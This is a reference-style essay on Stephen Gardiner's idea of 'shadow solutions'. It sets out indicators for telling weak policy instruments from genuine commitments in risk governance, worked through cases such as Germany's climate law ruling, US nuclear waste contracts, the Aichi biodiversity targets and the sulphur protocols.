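# Indicators for Telling Shadow Solutions from Genuine Commitments in Risk Governance

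## What shadow solutions are and what an indicator must detect

A shadow solution is a policy that its makers present as the answer to a serious problem, although it responds only to the narrower concerns of the people with power over it. The term comes from the climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner (2026), who uses it in *We Never Had Paris* for proposals that leave the real problem alone and serve "the much more limited concerns of those with the power to influence policy". An example is when political leaders accept a deal that protects vested interests and their own constituents, then announce it as a great victory for humanity and future generations. Gardiner writes about international climate policy, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but he intends the analysis to apply more widely. *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, his reply to commentators, lists nuclear proliferation,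 long-lived nuclear waste, intensive agriculture, financial deregulation and artificial intelligence as problems that plausibly have the same structure, though it doesn't argue for each one.

A genuine commitment, the opposite of a shadow solution, aims at the real problem and leads those who make it to act differently than they otherwise would. The two can look much alike to an outside observer, since both come with speeches, targets and dates. An indicator is an observable feature of an instrument (a treaty, law, pledge or company policy) that occurs more often among shadow solutions than among genuine commitments. If nine in ten shadow solutions and nine in ten genuine commitments set a target for a distant year, that feature doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

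### Benefits now, costs later

Gardiner's explanation starts from a problem whose benefits come now and whose harms come later. He sets it out in an idealised model that he calls the tyranny of the contemporary. Groups of people, G1, G2, G3 and so on, live one after another without overlapping. Each group cares only about its own period, and can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can also gain a modest benefit by doing something that severely harms its successors. Under these assumptions every group does so, because the harm falls on people it does not care about. The harm also accumulates, so G2 suffers only from what G1 did, while G4 suffers from what G1, G2 and G3 did.

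If each group takes a benefit b and causes a loss c to every later group, the nth group ends up with b − (n − 1)c. G1 gains b and loses nothing. If c is larger than b, every group after G1 is worse off than if everyone had abstained, and each is worse off than the one before.

Burning fossil fuels roughly fits the model. People enjoy the energy today, while 15 to 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years, according to figures Gardiner quotes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

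Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, explains why the usual remedies for cooperation problems do not work here by comparing the model with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard picture of countries that pollute a shared resource. In the prisoner's dilemma, every country would rather that all restrain themselves than that none do, yet each prefers not to restrain itself whatever the others do. Countries can escape because they exist at the same time, so they can agree on penalties or trade restraint on one matter for favours on another. Generations in the model do not overlap, so G5 cannot penalise G1. G1 also gains nothing from cooperating, and once it refuses, its successors lose a reason to hold back. Real generations do overlap, and Gardiner expects real cases to fit the model only imperfectly, but he does not think overlap removes the problem.

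A group that benefits by burdening its successors has a motive to hide it. Gardiner calls the resulting distortion of thought and speech moral corruption, and his 2006 article lists eight forms: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. Shadow solutions are a form of pandering. He already describes in that article a generation that negotiates weak global accords, hails them as achievements, and so exploits its position in time without admitting it "either to others, or, perhaps more importantly, to itself".

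### Three versions of one problem

When governments negotiate over a shared danger, the problem they face depends on whom each government serves. Gardiner distinguishes three versions. In the stewardship version, each country's leaders fairly reliably protect all its citizens indefinitely into the future. In the generational version, leaders promote only the interests of current citizens, perhaps mainly the older and more powerful ones, who care about what happens within their own lifetimes. In the elite version, political and economic leaders promote their own interests and consider only the next few elections or business cycles.

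Each version is a real problem of cooperation that governments can solve by agreement, but the agreements would differ. Gardiner expects a policy biased toward older people to favour solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), forty-year adaptation plans and military investment, and to do much less to cut emissions. Suppose a group of governments signs a treaty that slows warming a little and pays for sea walls designed to last forty years. Every party complies, and the coasts stay dry for as long as the signatories live. The treaty solves the generational version of the problem. A steward would call it a failure, because emissions continue and the people alive when the walls fail will face the consequences. The elite version requires even less. An agreement that gets its signatories past the next election without upsetting a major industry may solve it completely. Either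 treaty becomes a shadow solution when leaders describe it as protection for future generations.

In an exchange about game theory, Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler compared countries to hunters who settle for hares, which each can catch alone, although all of them would do better by hunting a stag together. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replied that governments biased toward the present generation may already have their stag, because weak action may be the result they like best. If so, advice on how to cooperate more effectively will not produce stronger policy, because a lack of cooperation is not the problem.

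A shadow solution can therefore involve a good deal of action. In a 2011 book from which he later quotes, Gardiner worked through a deliberately crude model of four generations of the rich and powerful, two of which make the decisions in each twenty-year period. From 1990 to 2009, one generation resists action and the other accepts only measures that benefit everyone at once, so very little happens. From 2010 to 2029, one still resists, while the other will go modestly further. From 2030 to 2049, one supports a substantial effort to cut emissions, but the main push goes into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research. Effort rises in each period as the threat comes closer to the people in charge, even though they become no more concerned about later generations. An observer who looked only at the trend in effort would wrongly conclude that governments were learning to care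 about the future.

A shadow solution does not require anyone to lie. Some of Gardiner's phrasing sounds like a charge of bad faith, as when he writes of leaders who claim to work on the stewardship version while they in fact pursue something else, but elsewhere he rejects that reading. When Christopher Preston worried that talk of corruption would offend well-meaning scientists who study geoengineering, Gardiner replied that his main subject is public discourse, not particular agents, and that in a setting prone to moral corruption their intentions perhaps "make little difference". In the 2026 paper he allows that sincere negotiators may have helped to lock in an ineffective approach. Because the charge does not depend on motives, which are hard to establish from outside, an assessor can look instead at what the instrument requires, of whom, by when, and what happens if nobody does it.

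### Strength and aim

The sea-wall treaty shows that an instrument's strength and aim need to be judged separately. An instrument is strong if it binds its makers, so that they act differently because of it. Its aim is the version of the problem it would solve. A genuine commitment needs both strength and the right aim. A sea-wall treaty with inspectors and heavy fines would be strong but would solve the wrong version of the problem. A solemn declaration that all future generations deserve protection would have the right aim, but without any duties attached it would have no strength.

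A natural measure of strength is depth, the gap between what an instrument requires and what its parties would have done anyway. Suppose a treaty requires a country to cut a pollutant by 20 per cent within ten years. If factory closures would have cut it by 18 per cent anyway, the depth is two percentage points. If they would have cut it by 25 per cent, the depth is zero, even though the country can report perfect compliance. Good compliance is therefore weak evidence of strength, because parties that promise only what they already intend to do will keep their promises. Gardiner does not define depth in these words, but he makes the same complaint about targets that countries have in effect already met. In his reply to the commentators, he adds that past climate commitments have often been better at signalling existing plans than at raising ambition.

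Depth is hard to measure because it depends partly on what the parties would have done without the instrument, which cannot be observed. Analysts have to estimate that behavior, often with data that the parties supply. Indicators can help because they are features that an outsider can check in a text or public record and that should correlate with depth or its absence.

The five indicators in this reference measure an instrument's strength but not its aim, so an instrument could pass all five and still be a shadow solution. A separate adequacy test is needed to judge whether it would address the real problem if its parties carried it out in full. Failing the indicators is more informative, because an instrument that changes nobody's conduct cannot be a genuine commitment, whatever problem it is meant to address. Strength and aim overlap in one case, when an instrument pushes burdens onto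 successors. On Gardiner's theory, this is what a badly aimed policy does. It also counts against strength, because a promise that binds only one's successors leaves one's own conduct unchanged.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

One objection to Gardiner's charge is that it is hard to see what observation would count against it, and a charge that fits any conduct is not worth much. If governments do nothing about a long-term danger, he can attribute this to one generation passing burdens to the next. If they do a little, and later a little more, he can call it an evolving shadow strategy. He says himself that his analysis "anticipates both action and change".

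Fritsch (2026), who has long been convinced of the theory's importance, writes in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets* that its general claims are loosely connected to the failures they explain, though he thinks this is acceptable in a philosophical diagnosis. He also reports a more direct challenge from Darrel Moellendorf, who argues that renewable energy has become cheaper than fossil fuel, so cutting emissions no longer requires the present generation to sacrifice for later ones. Fritsch is not persuaded, since emissions have kept rising and investors follow profit more than price. Still, Moellendorf's objection has the right form because it relies on a fact that anyone can check and that would, if it held generally, remove the premise of the whole model.

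One of Gardiner's two answers concerns baselines, meaning standards of comparison (below, "baseline" means the level or year from which a required change is measured). He says that defenders of the climate negotiations treat any improvement as a success and therefore as evidence against him, though he never predicted complete inaction. He thinks the fair comparison is with a policy designed to protect the older generation of decision-makers, especially elites, while keeping up an appearance of progress. Only progress well beyond what that policy would achieve, and of the right kind, would count against his theory. This makes the theory refutable in principle, but nobody has worked out how much a purely self-interested generation would do. Until someone does, a defender of the theory can always set that amount just above whatever governments have done.

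His other answer is that the theory has held up over time. It was "a bold hypothesis that could have been falsified by events", and for years other scholars resisted it or expressed confidence in the negotiations. This seems fair, because he made his forecast early and a demanding agreement in the following decades would have counted against it. But the theory's good record does not show whether any particular agreement is a shadow solution, and other explanations also predicted disappointment. Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, who find his case against Paris convincing, think that global diplomacy normally fails at problems this difficult. Gardiner replies that his concepts explain specific features of the failures, and he claims only that the theory is a necessary part of the explanation.

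Fixing indicators in advance avoids this difficulty when assessing a single instrument. Before reading the text, the assessor writes down which features will count as warnings and what would count as their absence, then applies the same standard to every instrument. An instrument can then pass, and if it does, the charge of weakness fails. Critics cannot defend that charge by pointing out that shadow strategies evolve. They may still argue that the instrument addresses the wrong problem, but they need separate evidence for that.

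Such a procedure also needs a case in which the indicators should be absent. The obvious candidate is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which Shahar and Schmidtz cite with approval. The Paris Agreement cannot serve as this case, or as one in which the indicators should be present. The indicators derive from Gardiner's complaints about that agreement, so finding them there would confirm nothing.

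### From four criteria to five indicators

Gardiner has criteria of his own, which date from an article of 2004 on what should follow Kyoto. He considered them clear and "not at all utopian":

- Ambition: a global cap on emissions, tighter than Kyoto's, that falls explicitly over time.
- Universality: a regime that expressly includes all countries, with restrictions that almost everyone accepts.
- Compliance: stricter rules, with no opt-out clauses and no renegotiating of future commitments on the strength of past failures, and with links to other matters such as trade and security.
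- Fairness: an equitable division of benefits and burdens, and just arrangements for the harms that nobody manages to avoid.

These four criteria describe a defensible climate regime, but they don't provide a method of detection. They mix strength (compliance) with aim (ambition and fairness), and software regulation, for example, has no direct counterpart to an emissions cap. They are also easy to satisfy on the surface. Gardiner shows how an optimist can read the headline provisions of Paris as progress on most of them, then argues the opposite from the details. Indicators therefore have to be applied to the detailed clauses about dates, definitions, penalties and procedure.

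The five indicators are these:

- Burdens that fall mainly on successors: most of the required effort comes due after the people who promised it have left office.
- Vague targets and easy baselines: nobody could say for certain that a party had missed its target, or the party had met it before signing.
- Missing verification and enforcement: nobody except the promiser checks whether it keeps the promise, or a breach costs less than compliance.
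- Promises that cost nothing to make: an insincere party could sign as cheaply as a sincere one.
- Reviews that cannot change anything: the parties reassess the instrument on schedule, and their obligations stay the same whatever they find.

Each instrument gets one of three grades on each indicator. The grade is "clear" when the warning feature is absent, "warning" when it is plainly present, and "mixed" when the instrument falls in between. An instrument is graded "mixed", for example, if it has outside inspectors but no penalties, or if its duties are firm for some parties and optional for others. Three grades are coarse, but a ten-point scale would suggest more precision than readings of legal and corporate texts have.

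The idea of a shadow solution, the three versions of the problem and the four criteria are Gardiner's. The separation of strength from aim, the wording of depth, the choice of these five indicators and the three grades are this reference's own synthesis. Much of the raw material comes from Gardiner's complaints about deferral, vagueness, targets met in advance, absent penalties and ineffective review, but he does not propose a checklist, and nobody has tested this one on a large sample of instruments. Each indicator therefore needs its own argument for why sincere and insincere parties should differ on it.

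## Burdens that fall mainly on successors

A government that promises a large cut in pollution for 2045 gets the credit this year, but the burden falls on its successors, who can cancel the promise. Leaders who want the cut itself will usually try to get part of the work done before they leave office, because they have to worry about cancellation, while those who want only the credit have no such worry once the promise is announced. Distant dates should therefore be more common among shadow solutions than among genuine commitments. Scheduling the effort this late, or backloading, is the first of the five warning signs.

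Gardiner criticizes the Paris Agreement for depending heavily on what later governments would add to the first round of national pledges. By the estimates he cites, those pledges would have led to warming of between 2.6 and 3.6°C, while the agreed goal was well below 2°C.

### Why sincere promises also fail

Promises to act later are fragile even when they are sincere. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave economists the standard account of this problem, known as time inconsistency. A planner works out the best action for each future year. After the first year, the planner solves the problem again, taking what has already happened as given, and gets a different answer for the remaining years. In later work on taxation, Kydland and Prescott pointed out that this happens even when nothing about the future is uncertain.

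People act in advance on what they expect a government to do. A textbook example is a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. It announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere and the policy costs nothing. But if they build there anyway, levees become cheaper than letting a few hundred occupied houses flood. People who foresee this will build, and the government will pay for the levees.

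A carbon tax that starts in fifteen years has the same weakness. It is meant to make firms replace their furnaces before it starts. Firms that doubt it will happen keep their old furnaces. When the tax is due, it would force these firms to close, so their owners and workers protest and the government postpones it.

The planner in this theory has the same goals throughout, but real successors may have different goals, and they never made the promise. Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" recommends binding policy by rules instead of deciding case by case. A rule helps only if it is harder to change than the decision it replaces, and a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted.

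### How much of a late promise to expect

A simple formula turns this into a measure. Let e(t) be the effort due in year t, and let h be the probability in each year that somebody cancels the promise. Effort due in year t arrives only if the promise has survived t years, which has probability (1 − h)^t. Expected delivery is the sum over all years:

D = Σ e(t)(1 − h)^t

Suppose h is 5 per cent, which is close to a one-in-five chance of repeal at each four-yearly election. If a promise of 100 units of effort is spread evenly over 20 years, it requires 5 units a year, and its expected delivery is 5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰), or about 61 units. If the same promise puts 80 units into the last five years and spreads the other 20 over the first fifteen, expected delivery falls to about 45. The table adds a front-loaded schedule, with 80 units in the first five years, and two other values of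 h.

| Schedule for 100 units over 20 years | h = 2% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units in the first five years | 91 | 79 | 65 |
| Even | 81 | 61 | 40 |
| 80 units in the last five years | 73 | 45 | 22 |

The schedule matters more when a promise is more likely to be abandoned. At an abandonment rate of 2 per cent, a backloaded promise delivers about a tenth less than one spread evenly over time, and at 10 per cent it delivers nearly 50 per cent less.

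Nobody knows h for a particular law or pledge, so the formula is better for comparing two schedules than for forecasting either. It also doesn't account for successors who strengthen a promise, as sometimes happens.

But a constant h probably overstates what backloading would deliver, because the temptation to cancel grows with the size of the bill. If h rose to 10 per cent in the last five years, the backloaded schedule would deliver about 41 units. Delay can also increase the bill. Gardiner quotes a 2020 United Nations estimate that, compared with a serious start in 2010, the yearly emission cuts needed had roughly doubled for 2°C and roughly quadrupled for 1.5°C. Early effort reduces the temptation to cancel, because a firm that has already bought a clean furnace loses money if the government drops the rule before its competitors have met it.

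### The German climate order

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on a law with this kind of defect. The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits for each sector of the economy. It set no limits for the years after 2030 and only instructed the government to set some in 2025. An earlier government plan had included a cut of at least 70 per cent by 2040, but the Act omitted this milestone, as the court noted in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*.

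The people who challenged the Act included German minors, residents of Germany's islands and coast, and people from Bangladesh and Nepal. They lost on most points. The court did not find that Germany had failed in its duty to protect life and health from climate change, or strike down the 55 per cent target as too weak. An official advisory council had calculated how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit under the Paris goal, and the Act's limits would have used up most of it by 2030. The court thought the calculation too uncertain to make this a breach of the constitution.

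Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected to the timing of emission cuts under the Federal Climate Change Act. Its summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), starts from the state's constitutional duty to reach climate neutrality at some point. Because carbon dioxide mostly stays in the atmosphere, every tonne that the law permits now reduces what people may emit later. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so steep cuts after 2030 would restrict almost every freedom the constitution protects. A generous allowance today therefore already threatens the freedom of people who will be adults in the 2030s and 2040s, and the legislature has to justify it to them now. One generation may not use up large parts of the remaining carbon budget while making a relatively small share of the reductions, if that leaves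 the next with drastic cuts.

The court gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to specify how targets would develop after 2030, and left the existing limits in force meanwhile. It did not require exact figures for every year to 2050, but it found that a single new plan in 2025 was not enough and might come too late. The law had to set at least how often further plans would follow and ensure that they reached far enough ahead, and parliament could not simply let the government decide the size of the limits.

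The schedule was flawed because the pace of cuts would have had to rise by half after 2030, just as the cheap cuts ran out. If Germany had exactly met its earlier target of a 40 per cent cut by 2020, and neutrality is counted as a 100 per cent cut, the Act required 15 percentage points in the 2020s, or 1.5 a year. That left 45 points for the two decades to 2050, or 2.25 a year.

Parliament amended the Act within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent, adding a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and bringing neutrality forward to 2045. On the same assumptions, the yearly pace became nearly even, at 2.5 points in the 2020s, 2.3 in the 2030s and 2.4 from 2040 to 2045.

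A court cannot remove the risk of cancellation (h) altogether. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that a later government reversed parts of the amendment. Critics argue that German policy no longer complies with the ruling. The order gives those critics grounds to sue, which makes cancellation harder.

### Spent nuclear fuel in the United States

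Collecting money early appears to be a way to avoid leaving costs to successors. The United States tried this with spent fuel from nuclear power stations. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, power companies paid fees and the federal government undertook to dispose of their waste, "beginning not later than January 31, 1998". Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, quote that clause and trace what became of it. The companies' customers bore the cost of the fees. The companies owed a one-time fee for fuel used before April 1983 and then a quarterly fee on the electricity they sold, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*.

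The government had no repository in 1998 and still has none. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, despite state opposition that proved lasting. The Obama administration halted the project, and Congress has provided no new money for it since fiscal year 2010, although the first Trump administration requested funding in three successive budgets. About 99,000 tonnes of commercial spent fuel had accumulated by May 2026, nearly all of it at the power stations that produced it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The total grows by about 2,200 tonnes a year.

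The companies sued for breach of contract and won damages. By July 2009 the government had paid them $565 million, and the Department of Energy expected the total to exceed $12 billion if it began accepting waste by 2020, as Cawley (2009) told Congress. In a January 2026 letter to the energy secretary, Representatives Mike Levin and August Pfluger cited the department's figures of $12.2 billion already paid and another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion still to come, according to Exchange Monitor's *Two House members urge DOE to revamp national waste management policy*. The expected total is now more than four times the 2009 estimate.

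The fees collected for nuclear waste disposal sit in a fund that held about $51 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Energy. The department stopped collecting them in 2014 after a court ordered it to.

Early payment failed here because the power companies paid but the department had to act. The department could build nothing until Congress voted to release the money, and each new Congress could refuse. The damages came out of a general Treasury account, so the breach did not reduce the department's own budget. Nobody had taken a step that would have been awkward to undo, such as opening part of a repository.

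Backloading explains only part of the failure. The Congressional Research Service points out that nuclear waste sites have been hard to develop worldwide, and Nevada would probably have fought an earlier deadline too. But the difficulty can be overcome. *US spent fuel storage liability increases while other countries develop geologic repositories* (2024), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes meaningful progress elsewhere.

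The contract the department began using for new reactors about seventeen years ago is better evidence of evasion than the original delay. It requires the government to remove a reactor's waste within ten years of the end of the operating licence, including any extension. With a typical 40-year licence and 20-year extension, that deadline falls about 70 years after the reactor starts. At a yearly cancellation risk of 5 per cent, a promise has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the government misses the deadline, the contract caps damages at $5 million a year in 2008 dollars. It also excuses failures that result from the inaction of Congress, which has provided no new money for Yucca Mountain since fiscal year 2010.

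After learning that breaking a promise was expensive, the government made its next promise due later and cheaper to break. Bowen and Ponangi accept that the change makes sense as a way to limit federal liability, but they observe that the department seems never to have explained it and that the foreseeable result is waste left for future generations to deal with.

### When late burdens are legitimate

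Three reasons for scheduling effort late are respectable, and none of them requires an assessor to trust the promiser's good intentions.

Suppose a law bans the sale of new oil boilers from next year. Boilers last twenty years and scrapping them early is wasteful, so emissions will fall slowly over two decades, which looks like backloading on a chart. But the lawmakers have accepted the political burden at once, since manufacturers and householders will be angry with them and not with their successors. For this reason, e(t) should count the effort the rule demands in each year, not the results that appear in that year.

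A commitment may leave work to successors because the technology does not exist yet or is getting cheaper. If the cost of a unit of effort falls by 5 per cent a year, a dollar promised for year t buys 1/0.95^t times as much as a dollar spent today. If the yearly risk of cancellation is also 5 per cent, the chance that anyone spends that dollar is 0.95^t, and the two effects cancel exactly. As a rough rule, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the yearly percentage fall in costs exceeds the yearly risk of cancellation. This rule still understates the case for acting early on problems like climate change, where harm accumulates in the meantime and costs often fall because somebody bought the early, expensive versions.

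A later deadline for parties that are poorer or did less to cause the problem, such as the grace period for poorer countries in the Montreal Protocol, is backloading only if richer countries also wait. Gardiner reports a lasting consensus in climate ethics that richer countries should carry most of the burden, at least at first.

Promisers can give any of these reasons insincerely, so an assessor needs to check the length of the delay and the interim steps. The length should match the reason given. Boilers that last twenty years can't justify a forty-year wait. Interim steps should fall within the promisers' own time in office, count toward the same final target, and be large enough to matter. Germany's original Act set yearly limits for the 2020s but still left too much for later.

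Funding makes a commitment more convincing if successors can't easily withhold it. Bowen and Ponangi mention a proposal to give responsibility for American waste disposal to a new single-purpose organisation with immediate access to the companies' fees, which would remove the yearly vote that left the fund idle. A first move that is expensive to reverse is even more convincing. If a government closes a coal mine and lets it flood, its successor must either keep the policy or pay to dig the mine again. In the formula, such moves lower h for all the remaining effort.

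### The test and its grades

An instrument should be judged by how much of the required effort falls due while the people who promised it are still accountable for it, and by what they have done to make the rest hard to cancel.

"Most of the effort" needs a standard of comparison, because any long programme leaves most of its work to successors. A government with five years left in office would do only a quarter of a twenty-year programme even if the work were spread evenly. The fair test is therefore to compare the promisers' share of the work with the share an even schedule would have given them. When their departure date is unknown, as with company directors, five years is a workable assumption.

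- **Clear:** the promisers carry at least an even share of the effort. They may carry less if an outsider can check the reason for the delay and they have also taken substantial interim steps, committed money that successors can't easily withhold, or made a first move that is expensive to reverse. Germany's Act as parliament amended it in 2021 earns this grade, though the later reversals would need a fresh assessment.
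- **Mixed:** the promisers carry less than an even share, and they offer either a good reason or some protection against cancellation, but not both. The German Act of 2019 belongs here, with its binding limits up to 2030 and its blank after that. So does the American law of 1982, which collected real money early but left the government's own duty to a later decade.
- **Warning:** little or nothing falls due in the promisers' time, and a successor could cancel the rest at almost no cost. The American contract for new reactors is a plain example.

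## Vague targets and easy baselines

A promise can have an early enough deadline and still require nothing of the people who made it. The wording may be so vague that no outcome would count as a breach, as when a government promises to do its best for clean rivers. Or the target may be precise, but the government would have met it without the promise.

Vague targets and easy targets need separate tests. A target is vague if two informed observers with the same facts would disagree about whether the party had kept its promise. It is easy if the party would have met it without making the promise.

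Vague targets and easy baselines should both be more common among shadow solutions than among genuine commitments. A government that doesn't plan to change its conduct wants a promise that nobody can show it has broken, and either fault provides one. A government that plans to act will bear real costs, so it has a reason to want exact and demanding terms, at least for everyone else. Weak legal force, by contrast, doesn't make a promise harder to check. When negotiators at Paris changed "shall" to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets, observers could still tell whether a country had done what the clause described.

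### The wording of the Aichi targets

The most direct evidence on wording comes from nature conservation. In 2010, governments meeting in Aichi, Japan, adopted 20 targets under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, most with a 2020 deadline. In *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress*, Green, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) split these into 54 elements and asked 441 specialists to score them from 0 to 10 on qualities such as being measurable, unambiguous, realistic and ambitious, but only 49 took part. The researchers compared each element's median score with the progress grades in two global assessments.

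Elements that the experts rated as more measurable, less ambiguous and more realistic made more progress in both assessments. Based on the published coefficients, each extra point for measurability was associated with about two and a half times the odds of a higher progress grade. Specific wording fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. Ambition had no significant relationship with progress, but this was a weak test because the experts gave most elements similar ambition scores.

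The study's progress grades are a weakness because governments report their own progress to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and neither assessment independently measured what each government had done. This probably hides part of the link between clear wording and progress, because a government with a vague duty can more easily report that it is doing well. The experts' scores are a bigger worry. The experts gave them in early 2018, when the first assessment had been public for more than three years, and may have called a target realistic because they knew it was going well. The study also analysed each quality separately, although many of the scores rose and fell together, so it can't show which quality mattered. Green and colleagues call their results indicative.

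Realism had the strongest link with progress, which should make an assessor cautious. A target may be realistic because it requires little, in which case progress toward it is not evidence of depth.

Target 11, on protected areas, has both faults. Its numerical part, the share of the world's land to be protected, was on track. Four other elements, requiring protected areas to be well managed, well connected, representative and in the places that matter most for wildlife, scored much lower on wording and were unlikely to be met. Governments had often placed protected areas in remote mountains that faced little pressure. They could also count land under "other effective area-based conservation measures", a phrase with no agreed definition until 2018, two years before the deadline.

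Clear wording was not enough to make the programme as a whole succeed. By the final count in 2020, the world had achieved seven of the programme's 60 elements, according to Dialogue Earth's *World has failed on biodiversity targets*.

### Lofty goals that bind nobody

Many treaties state a distant ideal without obliging anyone to reach it. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, looked for cases in which such a goal had changed policy. They searched 696 environmental agreements for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, and found 93 treaties that relied only on such a goal. After excluding small local problems, they were left with 80 treaties in eight groups, on subjects ranging from climate change before the Paris Agreement to fisheries, desertification and plant pests.

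In five of the eight groups, they found no costly change of policy that the goal could explain. In a sixth, tanker owners did fit expensive equipment to reduce oil discharges, but the rules followed an American threat to impose stricter ones alone. That left acid rain, where the goal may have added slightly to the pressure on a reluctant British government, and the ozone layer, where it may have helped campaigners and willing governments push for a faster phase-out. Even there, they could not show that the goal was necessary.

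Two out of eight is an upper limit, because the study counted every case in which an effect couldn't be ruled out. But it left out treaties that paired a goal with binding technical targets, so it doesn't show how much better those perform. Some of the goals it accepted as specific would also fail the observers' test, since few people could say what would count as failing to "combat desertification".

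The coding of the texts may be more useful here than the case studies. Among agreements with binding technical targets, 43 per cent received the top grade for specificity and 21 per cent the top grade for ambition. Among those without such targets, 17 per cent received the top grade for specificity and 52 per cent for ambition. Governments tend to be vaguer when they aim higher. Benveniste and colleagues attribute the vaguest texts to weak consensus, a more charitable explanation than insincerity, but the resulting duty is equally empty in either case.

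A goal can also be exact for the world but vague for each country. The Paris limits of 1.5°C and 2°C are numbers, but if warming passes them, nobody will be able to say which country broke its promise. Talks on dividing the permitted emissions among countries failed at Copenhagen in 2009. An assessor should therefore apply the observers' test to each party's own duty rather than to the collective aim.

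### When vague wording is defensible

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work involved in writing and applying each. Rules usually take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle their content before anyone acts. Standards get their content afterwards, usually from a court, so they take more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what they mean and judges have to decide.

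The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose an exact rule costs $1 million to work out, and each case under a standard costs $10,000 more to settle. The rule is cheaper only if there are more than 100 cases. A rule makes sense for a duty that applies to millions of drivers, but may not for one about a rare or unfamiliar danger. Rules also tend to catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, and Kaplow weighs this problem alongside cost.

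This defence of standards works only if somebody eventually supplies the missing content. Germany's constitution contains only a general commitment to protect the natural foundations of life, but a German court could turn that wording into a duty to set emission targets beyond 2030. Most treaties have no such court, and if nobody else has the authority to decide what a phrase means, it stays vague.

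The Paris Agreement is an intermediate case. It expects each country's pledge to reflect its "highest possible ambition", and Mayer (2024), in *The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, considers what that phrase would require if taken seriously. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that countries are not free to pledge whatever they like. But the opinion is not binding, and no body can reject a pledge that falls short.

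Scientific uncertainty is another good reason to delay setting a numerical target. The first European protocol on sulphur pollution, in 1985, set the same percentage cut for every participating country. Nine years later, negotiators replaced it with separate national limits, based on models of how much damage sulphur does to different ecosystems.

Vague wording can also bring in governments that would reject a numerical target. In the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, the parties agreed only that they "shall endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution. Britain signed it, refused the 1985 protocol, and accepted much deeper cuts in 1994.

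That convention led to its first numerical target within six years. The 1992 climate convention promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but governments did not recognise a temperature limit that partly defined "dangerous" until 2009. South-East Asian governments signed an agreement on haze from forest fires in 2002 but did not adopt a roadmap for carrying it out until 2016.

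Nobody can know at signing which path an instrument will take, but an assessor can check whether the text names a body with the authority to interpret the standard and a date by which that body must make it precise. The date must leave parties enough time to act, and the 2018 definition under Target 11 came too late for that. *The aspirational politics of global net zero* (2026) makes a related case for firmer standards on what counts as conduct in line with net zero, because an aspiration alone leaves room for greenwashing.

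### How a 30 per cent cut can require nothing

An exact target may still be empty, depending on its baseline. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant this year and, because old factories are closing, will emit 90 units in ten years without any new policy. Its government promises a 30 per cent cut by then.

| Baseline for the 30 per cent cut | Baseline level | Emissions allowed in ten years | Cut needed below the 90 expected anyway |
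|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year, eight years ago | 140 | 98 | None |
| This year | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Official forecast for the deadline year | 130 | 91 | None |

If the promise were measured from the peak, the country could pollute more than it would have done anyway. The third baseline has the same effect because the government's forecast is too high. A realistic forecast of 90 would have allowed only 63 units.

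Gardiner says that once the United States had left the Kyoto Protocol, much of the remaining action was "preordained". One reason is that Kyoto measured emissions cuts from 1990 levels, and Russian emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy before governments agreed the protocol in 1997. Sometimes the parties choose their own baselines. A 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog, let countries that took its main option measure a 30 per cent cut from any year between 1984 and 1990. Isaksen (2018) records in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* that Switzerland chose 1984, Denmark 1985 and Italy 1990, while most others chose 1988.

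An old baseline can be fair, however. If every treaty counted from the year of signature, governments that expected one would delay their cuts until after signing, and those that had acted early would get no credit. The United States could make that complaint about CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals it had banned from most spray cans in the 1970s. A higher baseline needs a larger percentage cut to be equally strict. In the example, a 50 per cent cut from the peak year would allow 70 units, the same as a 30 per cent cut from this year's level.

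### Did the Helsinki Protocol require anything?

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions is a well-studied case of a target that was exact and perhaps easy. Each party had to cut its emissions by at least 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993. A country whose emissions had been falling by 2.7 per cent a year since 1980 would meet the target with no further effort. Its emissions would already have been about 13 per cent below the 1980 level when the protocol opened for signature.

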